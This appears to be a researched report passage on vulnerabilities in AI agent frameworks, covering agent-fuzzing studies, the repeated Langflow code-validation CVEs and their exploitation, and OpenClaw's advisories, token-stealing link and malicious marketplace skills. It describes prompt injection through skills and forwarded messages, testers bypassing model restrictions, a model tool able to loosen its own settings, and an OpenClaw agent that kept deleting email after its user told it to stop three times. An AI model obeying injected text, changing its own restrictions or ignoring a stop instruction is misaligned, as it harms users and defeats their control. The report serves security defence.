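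The dangerous function is still in ordinary code, so researchers can search for it. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue that the model usually gives an attacker a way to reach a familiar kind of weakness, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. They built a test application that could fetch web addresses for its users, and tried five attacks on it with seven models. The models differed widely in how susceptible they were, although the application had the same weakness each time.

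In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, a different group, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), built AgentFuzz, a tool that runs agents as well as reading their code. It uses a language model to write requests that should lead an agent towards a particular dangerous function. It then measures how close the agent came, rewrites the request and tries again. AgentFuzz reports a flaw only if its test text reaches the function.

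The group tested 20 popular open-source agents that offered a web service. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them, and the group confirmed by hand that attackers could exploit every one. The flaws had received 23 CVEs by publication. Testing an agent cost at most $6.90 in model fees.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also ran LLMSmith on the same 20 agents. It found 10 real flaws and raised 332 false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the testers had built a rival tool and LLMSmith's creators always intended to check its findings by hand. Even so, a maintainer with little time would struggle to find the 10 real flaws among 342 reports.

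AgentFuzz misses flaws too. The group reviewed 83 of the code locations it had not reported and found one vulnerable. An attacker could store hostile text there in one message and trigger it with the next, a two-step attack that AgentFuzz does not look for. There were nearly 800 such locations in total, so the tool may have missed around ten flaws, though an estimate based on one case is weak.

The review also found checks that worked. BiSheng, one of the agents, let only certain numbers reach a function that runs text as code, so an attacker could not send it anything useful. Many other developers had relied on the model to reject attacks. The instructions for TaskWeaver, an agent that Microsoft maintains, told the model to reject requests with potential security risks. In 14 of the 34 cases, the group had to bypass the model's restrictions before an attack worked, and it succeeded every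 time.

Other researchers have since widened the search. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 75 open-source projects, whose developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* looked for ways to make an agent use up its computer's resources until it stops working, and found 36 across 16 of the 20 agents it tested.

*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined five programs, most of them coding assistants. Its tool maps an agent's parts and defences, picks out likely attack routes, and tries each one in a conversation of up to five messages. It tested 70 routes and confirmed 44 flaws, taking an average of 40 minutes per agent.

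| Study | Software tested | Flaws found | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (LLMSmith) | 11 frameworks | 20 | 13 |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues (AgentFuzz) | 20 agents | 34 | 23 |
| *Autonomy Comes with Costs* | 20 agents | 36 | 15 |
| Lv and colleagues (AgentLens) | 5 agents | 44 | 12 |

The later studies count more kinds of flaw, so the rising totals do not prove that agents have become less safe. MetaGPT appears in both the first study and the last. Lv and colleagues found six flaws in it, three of which have CVEs. One lets MetaGPT run untrusted Python files without a sandbox, much like the flaws of 2023, and another lets it read files outside its workspace. The third leads MetaGPT to write insecure database code if an attacker's coding guidelines call for it. Liu and colleagues would not have counted the third, because they looked only for ways to run code or reach files through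 the framework itself.

The tools also produce different results on the same software. On Langflow, AgentLens found 11 flaws, AgentFuzz found three, and a third tool, Agent Audit, found none that the researchers could confirm. On the coding assistant Aider, AgentLens found eight, Agent Audit found three and AgentFuzz found none. A clean result from one of these tools is therefore fairly weak evidence that a project is safe.

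Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in 2026, and it found 15 of them. On its own, the language model that AgentLens uses found at most two in each of three attempts.

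## Langflow: a function reported in 2023 and exploited in 2025

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by connecting components on a screen. Liu and colleagues listed two flaws in it, one of them in a function that checked users' Python code. In April 2025 the security company Horizon3.ai disclosed that anyone who could reach a Langflow server could use this function to run code there without logging in. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within a month. They sent their code straight to the server rather than through a language model, so they did not need prompt injection.

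### A tool that runs its users' code

Langflow is a web application that a company can install on one server for many employees to use from their browsers. It had more than 50,000 GitHub stars and the backing of IBM and the software company DataStax when Sunkavally (2025) described the flaw for Horizon3.ai in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Users connect components, such as a language model, a prompt template and a database, into a "flow", and they can edit the Python code behind each component.

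A library might want an assistant that tells visitors its opening hours. A staff member could connect ready-made components for the model and the timetable, then write a short Python component to look up public holidays. Langflow would run that code on the library's server.

Langflow therefore let every logged-in user run any code on the server, and by design it had no sandbox. Four CVEs from 2024 described ways to run code in Langflow, but Sunkavally thought they looked "questionable" because they seemed to require that the attacker already had an account or that the owner had left the login off. That view is reasonable if everyone with an account is trusted, but it means that only the login stops an outsider from using this feature to take over the server.

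Sunkavally looked for a way past the login and found one within minutes of opening the source code. Langflow had an endpoint (a web address at which a program accepts requests) that checked Python code before a user added it to a flow, and it did not require the sender to log in.

The check was supposed to report mistakes, but it also executed part of the code it received. Code inside a function normally runs only when another part of the program calls the function. Langflow executed each function's definition without calling the function, but Python evaluates some parts of a definition immediately, so the check would run any code an attacker placed in those parts.

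### One flaw or two

Liu and colleagues had already listed this endpoint in their study, where they tested Langflow 0.2.7 and recorded remote code execution as CVE-2023-40977. They wrote that the function ran code only under limited conditions, which an attacker could bypass with a direct request. They marked the trigger as a request to the endpoint, whereas for most other flaws in the study it was a prompt. The other Langflow flaw, CVE-2023-42287, was in a function that loaded saved flows from files.

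The two reports almost certainly concern the same vulnerable code. Both name the same endpoint and describe an ineffective restriction on running code. Sunkavally also found the vulnerable code in the earliest versions of Langflow, which were then about two years old, and concluded that most or all versions before 1.3.0 were exploitable. Liu and colleagues tested a version in that range.

It is harder to settle whether the two CVE numbers refer to the same flaw, because the endpoint contained two mistakes. It ran code that it only needed to check, and it accepted that code without requiring a login. Liu and colleagues describe the first mistake but do not mention a login. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the organisation that issued the later number classified the flaw as missing authentication, meaning a failure to check who is making a request. NVD lists both missing authentication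 and code injection. The record for CVE-2025-3248 credits only Sunkavally, and its references do not include the 2023 number.

The earlier CVE number may never have been published. AKAOMA's *langflow CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2025), a page that tracks published CVEs, listed five for Langflow in June 2025, the earliest from June 2024. An organisation can reserve a CVE number without publishing the entry, and Liu and colleagues still gave the severity score as "Pending" in the final version of their study. If so, a scanner that relied on published CVEs could not have used that number to report the flaw.

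It is also unclear what Langflow's maintainers knew or did in 2023. Liu and colleagues wrote that they had promptly reported all the flaws to the developers, and their LLMSmith repository includes a folder for disclosures. But the CVE records contain no reply from Langflow and no mention of a repair. Any change the maintainers did make was not enough, since the endpoint still ran strangers' code in early 2025. A public CVE record in 2023 would at least have given users a reason to ask about the flaw.

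### From the second report to the attacks

The main events of 2025 were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Horizon3.ai reports the flaw privately through GitHub |
| 24 February | It posts a public request for the maintainers to read the private report |
| 25 and 26 February | It tries the reporting service HackerOne and then email; DataStax acknowledges the email |
| 5 March | The maintainers merge a fix |
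| 31 March | Langflow 1.3.0 comes out with the fix |
| 7 April | The CVE record appears |
| 9 April | Someone else publishes a working attack, and Horizon3.ai publishes its account |
| 5 May | CISA adds the flaw to its list of those that attackers have exploited |

The maintainers fixed the flaw quickly once they had seen the report, but Horizon3.ai needed four attempts through different channels to get an acknowledgement. Positive Security had similarly struggled to reach Auto-GPT's team in 2023. HackerOne processed the Langflow report on 17 March, 12 days after the maintainers merged the fix.

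Users then waited 26 days for a release that contained the fix. Langflow is open source, so during that time anyone following the code changes could study the fix and work out the flaw. Assigning a CVE number also took weeks. Horizon3.ai requested one from MITRE on 10 March and was still waiting on 1 April. It then asked the security company VulnCheck, which assigned one in a day.

Horizon3.ai's conduct is open to some criticism. It sells a product that tests customers' networks by attacking them, and on 28 February it added an attack on Langflow to that product. This helped its customers find vulnerable servers, but it also spread the means of attack before the maintainers had a fix. The company held back its public account until someone else had published an attack.

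On 8 April, CISA marked exploitation of the Langflow flaw as "none" and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack. It reversed both judgements on 5 May, according to the change history in OpenCVE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code* (2025). CISA had also marked exploitation as "none" for Auto-GPT's container escape and LangChain's maths flaw. The label records what the agency knew on the day it was assigned, so it is weak evidence of what happened over the following month.

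Public records show that attacks took place but give few details. GCVE lists CISA's entry as evidence of successful exploitation. It also includes data from the Shadowserver Foundation, which runs honeypots (decoy computers that record attempts to break in). Shadowserver first saw attempts on 6 May 2025 and was still seeing them on 22 July 2026, when it counted 32 connections. Honeypot data can't show how many real servers attackers have taken over.

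CISA gave US federal agencies until 26 May 2025 to apply the fix or stop using Langflow. Its entry first listed the flaw's use in ransomware attacks as unknown, but a later copy lists it as known. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* links a ransomware campaign called JadePuffer to this CVE. However, the company's table places the flaw in a different part of Langflow, so the campaign may have gained access another way.

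### A login in front of the same code

Version 1.3.0 required users to log in to reach the endpoint but did not change the check. Sunkavally noted that an ordinary user could still exploit the endpoint to gain the powers of a "superuser", Langflow's name for an administrator. He did not consider this a new problem, because ordinary users could already run code on the server in other ways. He also could not see why Langflow distinguished between the two kinds of account.

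By that reasoning the repair was complete, but it depended on the login working in every installation. The check it protected could have been done without running any code. In July 2025 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws and passes them to the software's makers, reported that strangers could still run code through the endpoint.

The programme sent its report to Langflow's GitHub account on 18 July. It asked for an update in September and for a fix in October, and in December it warned that it would publish the flaw without a fix, according to the timeline in a related Langflow advisory (Zero Day Initiative, 2026). The timeline lists no reply. On 9 January 2026, 175 days after sending the report, the programme published *(0Day) Langflow exec_globals Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026), which describes the flaw now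 called CVE-2026-0770. "0Day" marks a flaw that becomes public before a fix exists. In the related advisory, the programme wrote that the only useful protection was to restrict access to Langflow.

The usual 90-day deadline had long passed, and publication at least warned users who could limit access. Resecurity, which sells security services, dates the first attacks to 27 June 2026 and reports more than 220 attempts from 64 internet addresses before CISA listed the flaw on 21 July. The attackers looked for cloud passwords and other secrets, and tried to download malicious programs. Resecurity's figures count attempts and do not measure how many organisations lost anything.

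On 2 July 2026 IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) announced a repair to the check itself, in version 1.10.1. Langflow now compiles the code, translating it into a form that Python could run, but does not run it. Compiling catches syntax errors. It may miss a mistake that appears only when the definition runs, but the user will see it when they try the component. According to Resecurity, the developers also added an automated test to make sure the check does not start running code again.

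LangChain's maintainers had made a similar choice in 2023 when they replaced Python with a calculator library in the maths component. In both cases the feature worked without the dangerous ability, so removing that ability was better than guarding it. Langflow's maintainers could have removed it in March 2025, which would have protected servers where the login was off or failed, although logged-in users could still have run code through their own components.

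The same endpoint had by then collected at least six CVE numbers. Five of them compare as follows:

| CVE | Made public | Login needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-40977 | In the study by Liu and colleagues | Not stated | Unclear |
| CVE-2025-3248 | April 2025 | No | Login required from version 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | January 2026 | No | Not stated in the record |
| CVE-2026-0770 | January 2026 | No | Code no longer runs, from version 1.10.1 |
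| CVE-2026-8481 | July 2026 | Yes | Code no longer runs, from version 1.10.1 |

OSV's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) describes the flaw in almost the same words used for CVE-2026-0770 but names a different part of the request. Corgea lists the sixth number, CVE-2026-7873, as a code injection flaw in the validation endpoint.

The sources disagree about whether an attacker needed an account after version 1.3.0. The Zero Day Initiative and SonicWall, a maker of security equipment, describe the endpoint as open to anyone. MITRE's *CVE-2026-0770* lists version 1.4.2, which came after the login fix, as affected. IBM describes an attack by logged-in users in all versions from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. A setting that logs visitors in automatically may explain part of the difference, since it would let anyone meet the login requirement. Resecurity mentions that attackers check for such a setting.

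IBM's severity score for the attack that requires an account is 9.9, above the 9.8 for the attack without one. Needing an account lowers the score because it makes the attack harder, but IBM also assumed that the damage could spread beyond Langflow to other systems, which raised the score by more.

The disagreement over which versions are affected matters more in practice. Resecurity lists versions 0.0.31 to 1.7.3 as affected by CVE-2026-0770, but says the flaw was fixed in 1.10.1. A server running version 1.9 would therefore be safe according to Resecurity's range but critically vulnerable according to IBM's. IBM's range is the safer one to follow because it matches the release in which the code stopped running.

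### Other ways in

CISA had listed at least six Langflow flaws as exploited by early August 2026, five of them in that year.

| CVE | On CISA's list | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 5 May 2025 | The code check did not require a login |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 22 May 2026 | Other websites could send requests to Langflow through a user's browser |
| CVE-2026-33017 | By July 2026 | Visitors to a public flow could replace its code |
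| CVE-2026-55255 | By 9 July 2026 | A flaw affecting several components |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 21 July 2026 | The code check still ran code |
| CVE-2026-9198 | By 5 August 2026 | Strangers could combine several functions to run code |

CVE-2025-34291, like the AutoGPT flaw of 2024, involved cross-site request forgery. Particle.news' *CISA Adds Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One to KEV* explains that Langflow was too permissive about requests from other sites and lacked a standard protection against forged ones. Combined with an endpoint that ran code, these weaknesses let an attacker take over the system. Requiring a login does little to stop such an attack, because the forged request comes from a logged-in user's browser. The article also cites security reports that link attacks on Langflow to MuddyWater, an Iranian hacking group, but its account of that evidence is second-hand.

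CVE-2026-33017 was in a feature that had to work without a login. Langflow lets owners publish a flow so that anyone with the link can use it, as the library would want for its opening-hours assistant. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379*, the endpoint for public flows also let visitors include a replacement flow in their requests. Langflow then ran any Python code it contained, instead of the flow the owner had saved. OSV distinguishes this from CVE-2025-3248, which the maintainers had fixed by adding a login.

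That remedy would have defeated the purpose of a public flow. Langflow had to let visitors send questions to the saved flow without letting them rewrite it. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* describes another flaw in the same feature, again involving Python code in a visitor's request, so the earlier repair was probably incomplete. The maintainers fixed this second flaw in version 1.9.2.

The last flaw in the table had a similar result. Attackers without an account could chain several of Langflow's functions to run code in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. Paganini (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.8 in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*. ThaiCERT had reported the listing of CVE-2026-55255 a month earlier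 in *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026).

To prevent these attacks, the developers needed to check who was sending each request and run code only from people authorised to supply it, as the developers of any web application that runs code must do. The attacks don't depend on what a language model writes, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection, or a model that refused every harmful request, would not have prevented them.

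Langflow has also had a flaw involving code written by a model. Its built-in assistant can write components for the user, and it ran the model's code in a step that was supposed only to validate it. GCVE's *GHSA-V8HW-MH8C-JXFC* describes the flaw as more serious on a shared or public server than on a single-user laptop. The developers had made the same validation mistake with code from requests.

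More people are now looking for such mistakes. AKAOMA listed five published CVEs in June 2025, and Corgea later listed 89 advisories. The two sites may count differently, and some of the 89 seem to overlap, since six numbers refer to one endpoint. But Corgea's list also includes new kinds of flaw. One let users read files from other people's projects, and another let attackers run code through an agent for data tables, a type of component that had already caused problems in LangChain.

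### Servers that strangers can reach

A flaw like CVE-2025-3248 matters most when a server is open to the internet. Sunkavally reported more than 500 such Langflow installations in April 2025, using data from Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected computers. That count is a poor guide to the total at risk, because some of the installations may already have had the fix, version 1.3.0, and the scan misses servers inside company networks, which are open to anyone who gets into the network. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC) notes in *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Identifed in LangFlow* that people often run Langflow on developers' own computers and internal servers as well as in the cloud.

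Even a few hundred servers are worth attacking because they hold the passwords or keys that flows need for every service they connect to, such as a model provider, a company database or a cloud account. An attacker who takes over a server can copy them all and use them elsewhere. Upgrading Langflow does not cancel stolen passwords or keys, so Resecurity advises owners of exposed servers to replace their keys and look for signs of intrusion even after upgrading.

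The problem extends beyond Langflow. Wang and colleagues studied the language model supply chain, meaning the models, libraries, frameworks and plugins that developers combine into an application. They counted 529 vulnerabilities and found 63,243 public deployments affected by those that an attacker could exploit remotely. These deployments involve many projects and many kinds of flaw, so they are not necessarily all as easy for a stranger to take over as an old Langflow installation.

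Errors in the vulnerability records can also distort counts of this kind. A researcher who is not allowed to attack other people's servers usually has to compare the version each one runs with the versions listed as affected. For CVE-2026-0770, a count based on MITRE's or Resecurity's list would miss the servers running 1.8 or 1.9 that IBM considers vulnerable.

Many deployments remained vulnerable after the fix was published, but their number does not explain why. Some owners may never have heard of the flaw, some may have put off an upgrade that could break their flows, and others may have forgotten that the server exists. Sunkavally worried most about the last group, and warned that a single installation set up without the knowledge of a company's security staff could be enough for a breach. The continuing attempts on Shadowserver's honeypots are consistent with many servers still being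 vulnerable, although automated scanning takes so little effort that attackers may keep trying an old flaw when few servers still have it.

Even owners who upgraded promptly remained exposed. Installing version 1.3.0 on its release day closed the hole that attackers used that spring, but owners needed further upgrades for the flaws of 2026, and CVE-2026-0770 had no fix for months after it became public. Sunkavally recommended keeping newly developed AI tools off the internet where possible, and putting any that had to be exposed on an isolated network or behind the company's own login system. Following this advice would have blocked direct attacks by strangers on the code check in both 2025 and 2026, whatever version the owner was running. The advice is less useful for a public flow, which strangers are meant to reach, but the owner can still run Langflow on a separate server and give it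 only the keys that the flow needs.

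## OpenClaw: the popular open-source agent of 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram and carries them out using its user's computer and online accounts. It spread even faster in early 2026 than Auto-GPT had in spring 2023. The maintainers fixed some serious flaws within a day and published hundreds of advisories. But people gave OpenClaw lasting access to their email, calendars and messages, and strangers could publish add-ons for it with almost no checks.

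### An assistant with access to accounts

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It became Moltbot after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. A post on the technology site Hacker News brought it to wide attention that month, according to *Agents Unleashed*.

Willison (2026) reported on 15 February that OpenClaw had 196,000 GitHub stars and 600 contributors, less than three months after its first commit. By 26 August it had about 388,000 stars, roughly twice AutoGPT's total, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). As in 2023, stars are a poor count of users. The security company AISLE wrote in February that millions of people were running OpenClaw, which is plausible but hard to check.

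According to its security programme, OpenClaw can run shell commands, read and write files, fetch web pages, send messages as the user, start tasks on a schedule and use connected services. Auto-GPT could do some of this, but a user started it for a particular goal, and its shell commands were off by default. OpenClaw instead waits for messages and remembers earlier ones. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* gives the example of a forwarded "Good morning" message whose hidden hostile instructions could still influence the agent a week later.

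Such access is risky even without an attacker. Willison describes a user who asked OpenClaw to check an inbox and suggest what to archive. The agent began deleting old email instead, and continued after the user had told it to stop three times. The user could interrupt it only by sending more messages.

The security company Trend Micro considered these risks common to all agents, but thought OpenClaw increased them by letting users grant it any permission without an enforced security check. It judged the program unsuitable for casual use.

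### A link that gave away control

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, connects the chat apps, the model and the component that runs commands. Users manage it through a web page called the Control UI. Their browser stores a token, a secret string that proves they are allowed to control the Gateway.

CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in this page. A link could make the page immediately connect to a different Gateway, without checking the address, and send it the token. An attacker who received the token could take over the user's real Gateway, change its sandbox and tool settings, and run code on the computer. The attack required only that the user had logged in to the Control UI and then clicked the link or visited a malicious site. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) explains that the attack worked even if the Gateway accepted connections only from the user's own computer, because the user's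 browser acted as a bridge. As with the AutoGPT flaw of 2024, the attacker did not have to deceive the language model.

The maintainers changed the page so that users must confirm any new Gateway address. This relies on the user's judgement, but people rarely change the address, so an unexpected request should stand out more than one of fifty requests to run a command.

Admin By Request, a company that sells access-control software, dates the fix to 29 January, less than 24 hours after the first report. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the release to 30 January and reports a severity score of 8.8. The advisory followed on 31 January and the CVE on 1 February, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-25253*. Auto-GPT's users had waited 12 days after the release of a fix for the advisories explaining it.

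No widespread exploitation had been confirmed when the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* told staff and students about the flaw. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-25253* records a public demonstration of the attack but no entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. As with Auto-GPT, home users may not have reported intrusions.

In February, Oasis Security reported a related flaw, which it named ClawJacked. According to Admin By Request, the maintainers again released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. Admin By Request lists ClawJacked under the same CVE number as the January flaw, but OSV gives 2026.1.29 as the fixed version for that number. If the number covers both flaws, OSV's range of affected versions is too narrow.

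Two other flaws gave an attacker control of the Gateway's settings. In the first, any program on the same computer could change the settings without logging in, and could run commands by doing so. OSV's *CVE-2026-25593* (2026) gives a score of 8.4 and lists version 2026.1.20 as fixed. The record appeared on 6 February, so users who upgraded promptly were probably safe before the flaw became public.

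The second, CVE-2026-45006, was more like Auto-GPT's container escape, because in both programs the part that needed restricting could change its own restrictions. OpenClaw's model had a tool for changing the Gateway's settings, and CraftedSignal explains that a compromised model could use it to write unsafe ones. Snyk, which tracks flaws in open-source packages, describes how prompt injection could lead the model to change settings reserved for the owner. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.23.

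### Hundreds of advisories

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified all 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April by the part of the system that failed.

| Where the flaw was | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Gateway's connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
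| Handing the model's requests to tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| The container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plugins | 28 | 6.0% |
| The text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

The Gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high.

Many of the chat flaws had a single cause. OpenClaw checks who sent a message before acting on it, and each of its 15 chat connections had its own code for this check. Some of these checks relied on account details that users could change, so a stranger could pass for an approved sender.

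OpenClaw repeated AutoGPT's mistake of judging a command by its text, and researchers found several unrelated ways around its command rules. The 39 container flaws reflect a different weakness. OpenClaw did not enforce isolation itself, so protection depended on how each owner had configured the container.

Suwansathit and colleagues also found that three flaws, each rated moderate or high, could be combined into a path from a model's request for a tool to code running on the computer, with no login required. A maintainer who ranks reports one at a time could easily underestimate their combined severity.

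Only 11 advisories concerned the text the model reads. That count is a poor measure of the danger of prompt injection, because maintainers usually publish advisories about flaws they can repair.

Steinberger reported 535 published advisories by 30 April, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 by 15 May. The figures imply four or five new advisories a day from mid-April to mid-May, down from about twelve a day in late February. The researchers could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw for 130 of the 602, which makes those repairs harder for outsiders to check.

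Steinberger gives the maintainers' side in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's blog. The maintainers had received 1,309 reports since 10 January and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, they closed 95. Some reports listed the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although it was built to run them. Steinberger wrote that handling a report used to mean stopping all other work, and that doing so "fifteen times a day breaks the process".

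The complaint is fair, and so is the maintainers' test of whether an attacker crossed a boundary that the project had promised to defend. But the maintainers also decide where those boundaries are. A large number of invalid reports shows that many reporters misunderstood or ignored the project's rules, but it doesn't show whether those rules protect users well enough.

Some of the reports came from automated tools. AISLE said its AI system had found 15 of the first 73 published flaws within a couple of weeks. AISLE was advertising its own product, but the maintainers did publish those 15. By comparison, one small team working by hand found Auto-GPT's two container escapes. OpenClaw's list of advisories is therefore long partly because it was inspected much more closely than Auto-GPT.

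### Add-ons from strangers

Users can extend OpenClaw with skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells the agent how to do a particular task. For example, a user might install a skill that explains how to look up train timetables. Anyone can publish skills on ClawHub, the project's marketplace.

OpenClaw treats an installed skill as a trusted source of instructions. An attacker on ClawHub therefore has an easier job than one who hides text on a web page, because the user installs the hostile text and the agent is supposed to follow it. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that delivered its program through the model's instructions alone, so the command rules never applied to it.

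On 1 February 2026, the security company Koi Security disclosed a large campaign of this kind, known as ClawHavoc. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data from Windows and macOS computers. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the campaign took little effort because a publisher needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings.

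Later studies searched ClawHub again. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports Koi's figures, while *Technical Report* (2026) and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) made their own counts.

| Who counted | Date of count or publication | Skills examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | February 2026 | 2,857 | 341, later 824 |
| Antiy, a Chinese security company | 5 February 2026 | Not stated | At least 1,184 |
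| *Technical Report* | May 2026 | An archived copy of ClawHub | 76 |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 20 April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 |

Koi first found that 12% of the skills it examined were malicious, and the April count found about 1%. The share on ClawHub probably fell, but the methods differed too much to measure the change. The 76 are only the skills the researchers had time to confirm by hand. Totals also depend heavily on copies, since attackers often publish one skill many times. Antiy traced its 1,184 skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

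ClawHub's maintainers began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for known threats. They later added a tool from NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions, and another from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Scanning helped, but malicious skills still got through. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills in seven marketplaces, including 262 previously undisclosed ones in three marketplaces that had security checks, ClawHub among them. In late June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more, including two that stole data from macOS computers.

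False alarms were also a problem. The maintainers closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* examines how the results from VirusTotal, NVIDIA's tool and a conventional code scan differ for the same skills. Some differences are natural, because a skill can contain harmful instructions for an agent without containing a harmful file.

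Removing malicious skills worked better than preventing them. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills found in April could still be identified on ClawHub, and all 23 carried a warning label. OpenClaw's installer is also meant to refuse any release that ClawHub has quarantined as malicious. Neither measure recovers passwords that a skill has already stolen, and people can still install skills from elsewhere.

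### Installations open to the internet

The largest published estimate comes from *ASTELD* (2026), which repeats other trackers' figures from late March 2026. They estimated that more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet. More than 30,000 had significant security risks, and attackers could take over more than 15,000 directly through known flaws.

Those 15,000 are about 3% of the total. Owners had left all of these installations reachable from the internet, which is a risk whenever someone finds a new flaw, but most were not open to a known attack at the time. The 15,000 alone are about thirty times the number of all exposed Langflow servers in April 2025.

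Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) gives a lower figure for April, 245,000. The drop from 500,000 does not prove that owners took half of the installations offline, since the two counts may have used different methods. Clawspiral's numbers also need caution because the site is unofficial and its headline calls all four flaws critical, although it rates one of them only high. The most serious flaw, scored 9.6, let attackers write files outside a sandbox by exploiting the moment between a check and the action it was meant to control.

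Neither count covers people who were exposed only through their browsers, as with CVE-2026-25253.

### What the maintainers changed

OpenClaw's security programme addresses several of the complaints that researchers had about Auto-GPT in 2023. It has a private reporting channel, a security email address and a named lead, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly. The maintainers aim to respond to reports of critical flaws within 24 hours and fix the flaws within seven days. They aim to fix high-severity flaws within 30 days.

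These arrangements came after the rush of users. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw lacked a mature disclosure process in the weeks when it attracted the most attention. The programme also gives low priority to reports that do not suggest a fix. This filters out careless automated reports, but it could delay a good report from someone who can demonstrate a flaw but does not know how to fix it.

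The maintainers also tried to stop old mistakes from returning. According to *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, a roadmap on OpenClaw's blog, they moved their file path checks into a shared library, as AutoGPT's team had done in 2023. Path traversal had been a recurring problem, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-32030* (2026) records one such flaw from March. The maintainers wrote 148 rules for checking new code, each designed to catch a repeat of an earlier flaw or review finding.

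According to the roadmap, approval requests arrive "faster than anyone can read them", and after a few minutes users switch to a mode that approves everything. The maintainers improved how OpenClaw displays commands hidden inside other commands, and later added an optional mode in which an automatic reviewer handles low-risk requests and passes others to the user. Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Claude Code.

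The security firm Trail of Bits then audited OpenClaw as part of a programme, funded with OpenAI's help, in which engineers and AI models look for flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in its first week. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own account, lists 24 confirmed flaws in OpenClaw, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. The maintainers fixed all those that needed action. Steinberger now works for OpenAI, which therefore had a stake in the result, although a separate firm did the review.

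The absence of critical flaws is encouraging after the 14 that the maintainers had published by the end of April. But the causes of the other flaws were familiar. Permissions got lost as a request passed through several steps, and some checks examined one thing while the program acted on another. Suwansathit and colleagues had identified much the same problem in the spring, when they criticised OpenClaw for enforcing trust separately in each part of the code. With that design, a patch to one part does little to protect parts added later.

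### The dispute over defaults

Critics and maintainers disagree most about who is responsible for a dangerous configuration. In February, twenty researchers published *Agents of Chaos*, which describes two weeks of attacks on six OpenClaw agents. Many of the attacks succeeded. Steinberger objected that the researchers had given the agents administrator powers and turned off the safeguards, then presented the results as normal. He wrote that OpenClaw is built for "one trusted person per agent", and that anyone who shares an agent with untrusted people also shares its access.

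That is a good answer to an experiment in which strangers give orders to someone else's agent, but a weaker one to indirect prompt injection, because an agent with a single trusted owner still reads email and web pages written by strangers.

The default settings are stricter than many critics suggest. Unknown senders must complete a pairing step before the agent will talk to them, the Gateway requires a login, and commands not on an allowlist need approval. But ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, notes that the sandbox in the August release was off by default. Auto-GPT, by contrast, ran the model's Python in a container in 2023. With the sandbox off, an OpenClaw user who tires of the prompts and approves everything may have no protection left.

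The August release also stored passwords and keys in unencrypted files, so anyone who could read those files could take over the accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had warned about the same weakness in an earlier version.

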